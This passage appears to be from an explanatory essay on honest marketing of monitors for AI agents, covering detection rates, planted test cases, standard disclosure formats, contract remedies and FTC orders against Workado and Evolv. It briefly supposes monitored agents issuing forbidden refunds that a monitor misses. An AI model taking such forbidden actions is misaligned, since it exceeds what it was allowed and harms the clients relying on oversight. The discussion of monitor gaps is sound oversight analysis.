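A promise about activity, such as reviewing every run, is easier to keep honestly than a promise about outcomes, but a company can keep it with a monitor that catches almost nothing. Many buyers will also assume it means failures will be caught, since they see no other reason to review every run. A company that promises to review runs should therefore publish its detection rate beside the promise.

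Larkfield can also promise an activity that produces evidence about outcomes. For example, it could plant 100 tests every month and publish how many its staff confirm, whatever the result. Larkfield controls whether it runs the tests and publishes the results, and clients will see if the confirmation rate falls. A promise to tell clients about every confirmed failure within 24 hours is similar, but it is easy to keep for a company that confirms few failures.

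### Whether careful sellers can compete

Many buyers will probably ignore a qualified claim or remember only its largest number. A company therefore has to put the limitation most likely to change the buyer's decision in the main sentence, as Larkfield did, rather than in a footnote. Technical buyers, who often choose the monitoring product, can read the full statement.

Commercial pressure is a harder problem. Suppose Larkfield advertises that it finds 80% of test cases, while a competitor whose monitor finds 30% advertises "99% accuracy". A buyer who compares 80 with 99 will choose the worse product. The FTC official in the Workado case similarly said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate sellers to reach customers.

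Enforcement helps, but it is slow. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later. Neither Evolv nor Workado had to pay a fine under its order. A company that breaks a final FTC order like Workado's faces a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. But a first false claim may cost a company much less than the sales it brings in.

Long disclaimers can mislead too. A buyer may take ten pages of figures as a sign of rigour and miss the line that excludes the agents they use. General warnings such as "no monitoring is perfect" don't help either, because they are equally true of a monitor that misses 1% of failures and one that misses 90%. The Evolv order shows how plain a notice can be. It specified the subject line and exact text of an email to schools, with the text under 200 words long, and banned any other message or attachment.

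A standard format would address several of these objections. If every seller filled in the same eleven rows, buyers could compare sellers quickly, and a blank row would be obvious. The format would also have to specify the denominators and the tests, or each seller would choose whichever suited it. Sellers would probably then tune their monitors to the shared tests, so an independent body would need to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

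Contracts can include details that don't fit in an advertisement. A client can require minimum coverage, notice before the seller changes the monitor, and the right to plant its own tests. The right to plant tests is probably the most valuable, because it lets the client measure the detection rate on the failures it cares about.

The contract should also specify what happens if the seller misses a commitment. When the commitment is to perform an activity, the remedy is often a discount. For example, a client paying $10,000 a month might get 10% back whenever coverage falls below 95%. This gives the seller a reason to fix its logging, but $1,000 won't compensate the client for a stolen database.

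A seller that wants to make a promise about outcomes can promise to pay for the failures it doesn't prevent. If forbidden refunds average $150, repaying the 46 that Larkfield missed would cost it about $6,900 a quarter. Larkfield could offer this while openly expecting to miss some, because it would be selling insurance. But it would then have less reason to look for misses, since it would lose money on each one found, so the client or an outside auditor should do the sampling.

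Clients may also want a right to cancel if the seller's claims turn out to be unsupported, which a regulator may not provide. The Evolv order gave this right to some schools, but it excluded those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. One commissioner argued that the FTC had no power to require it in this kind of case, and Ferguson, who voted for the order, thought it was "on the very edge of its authority".
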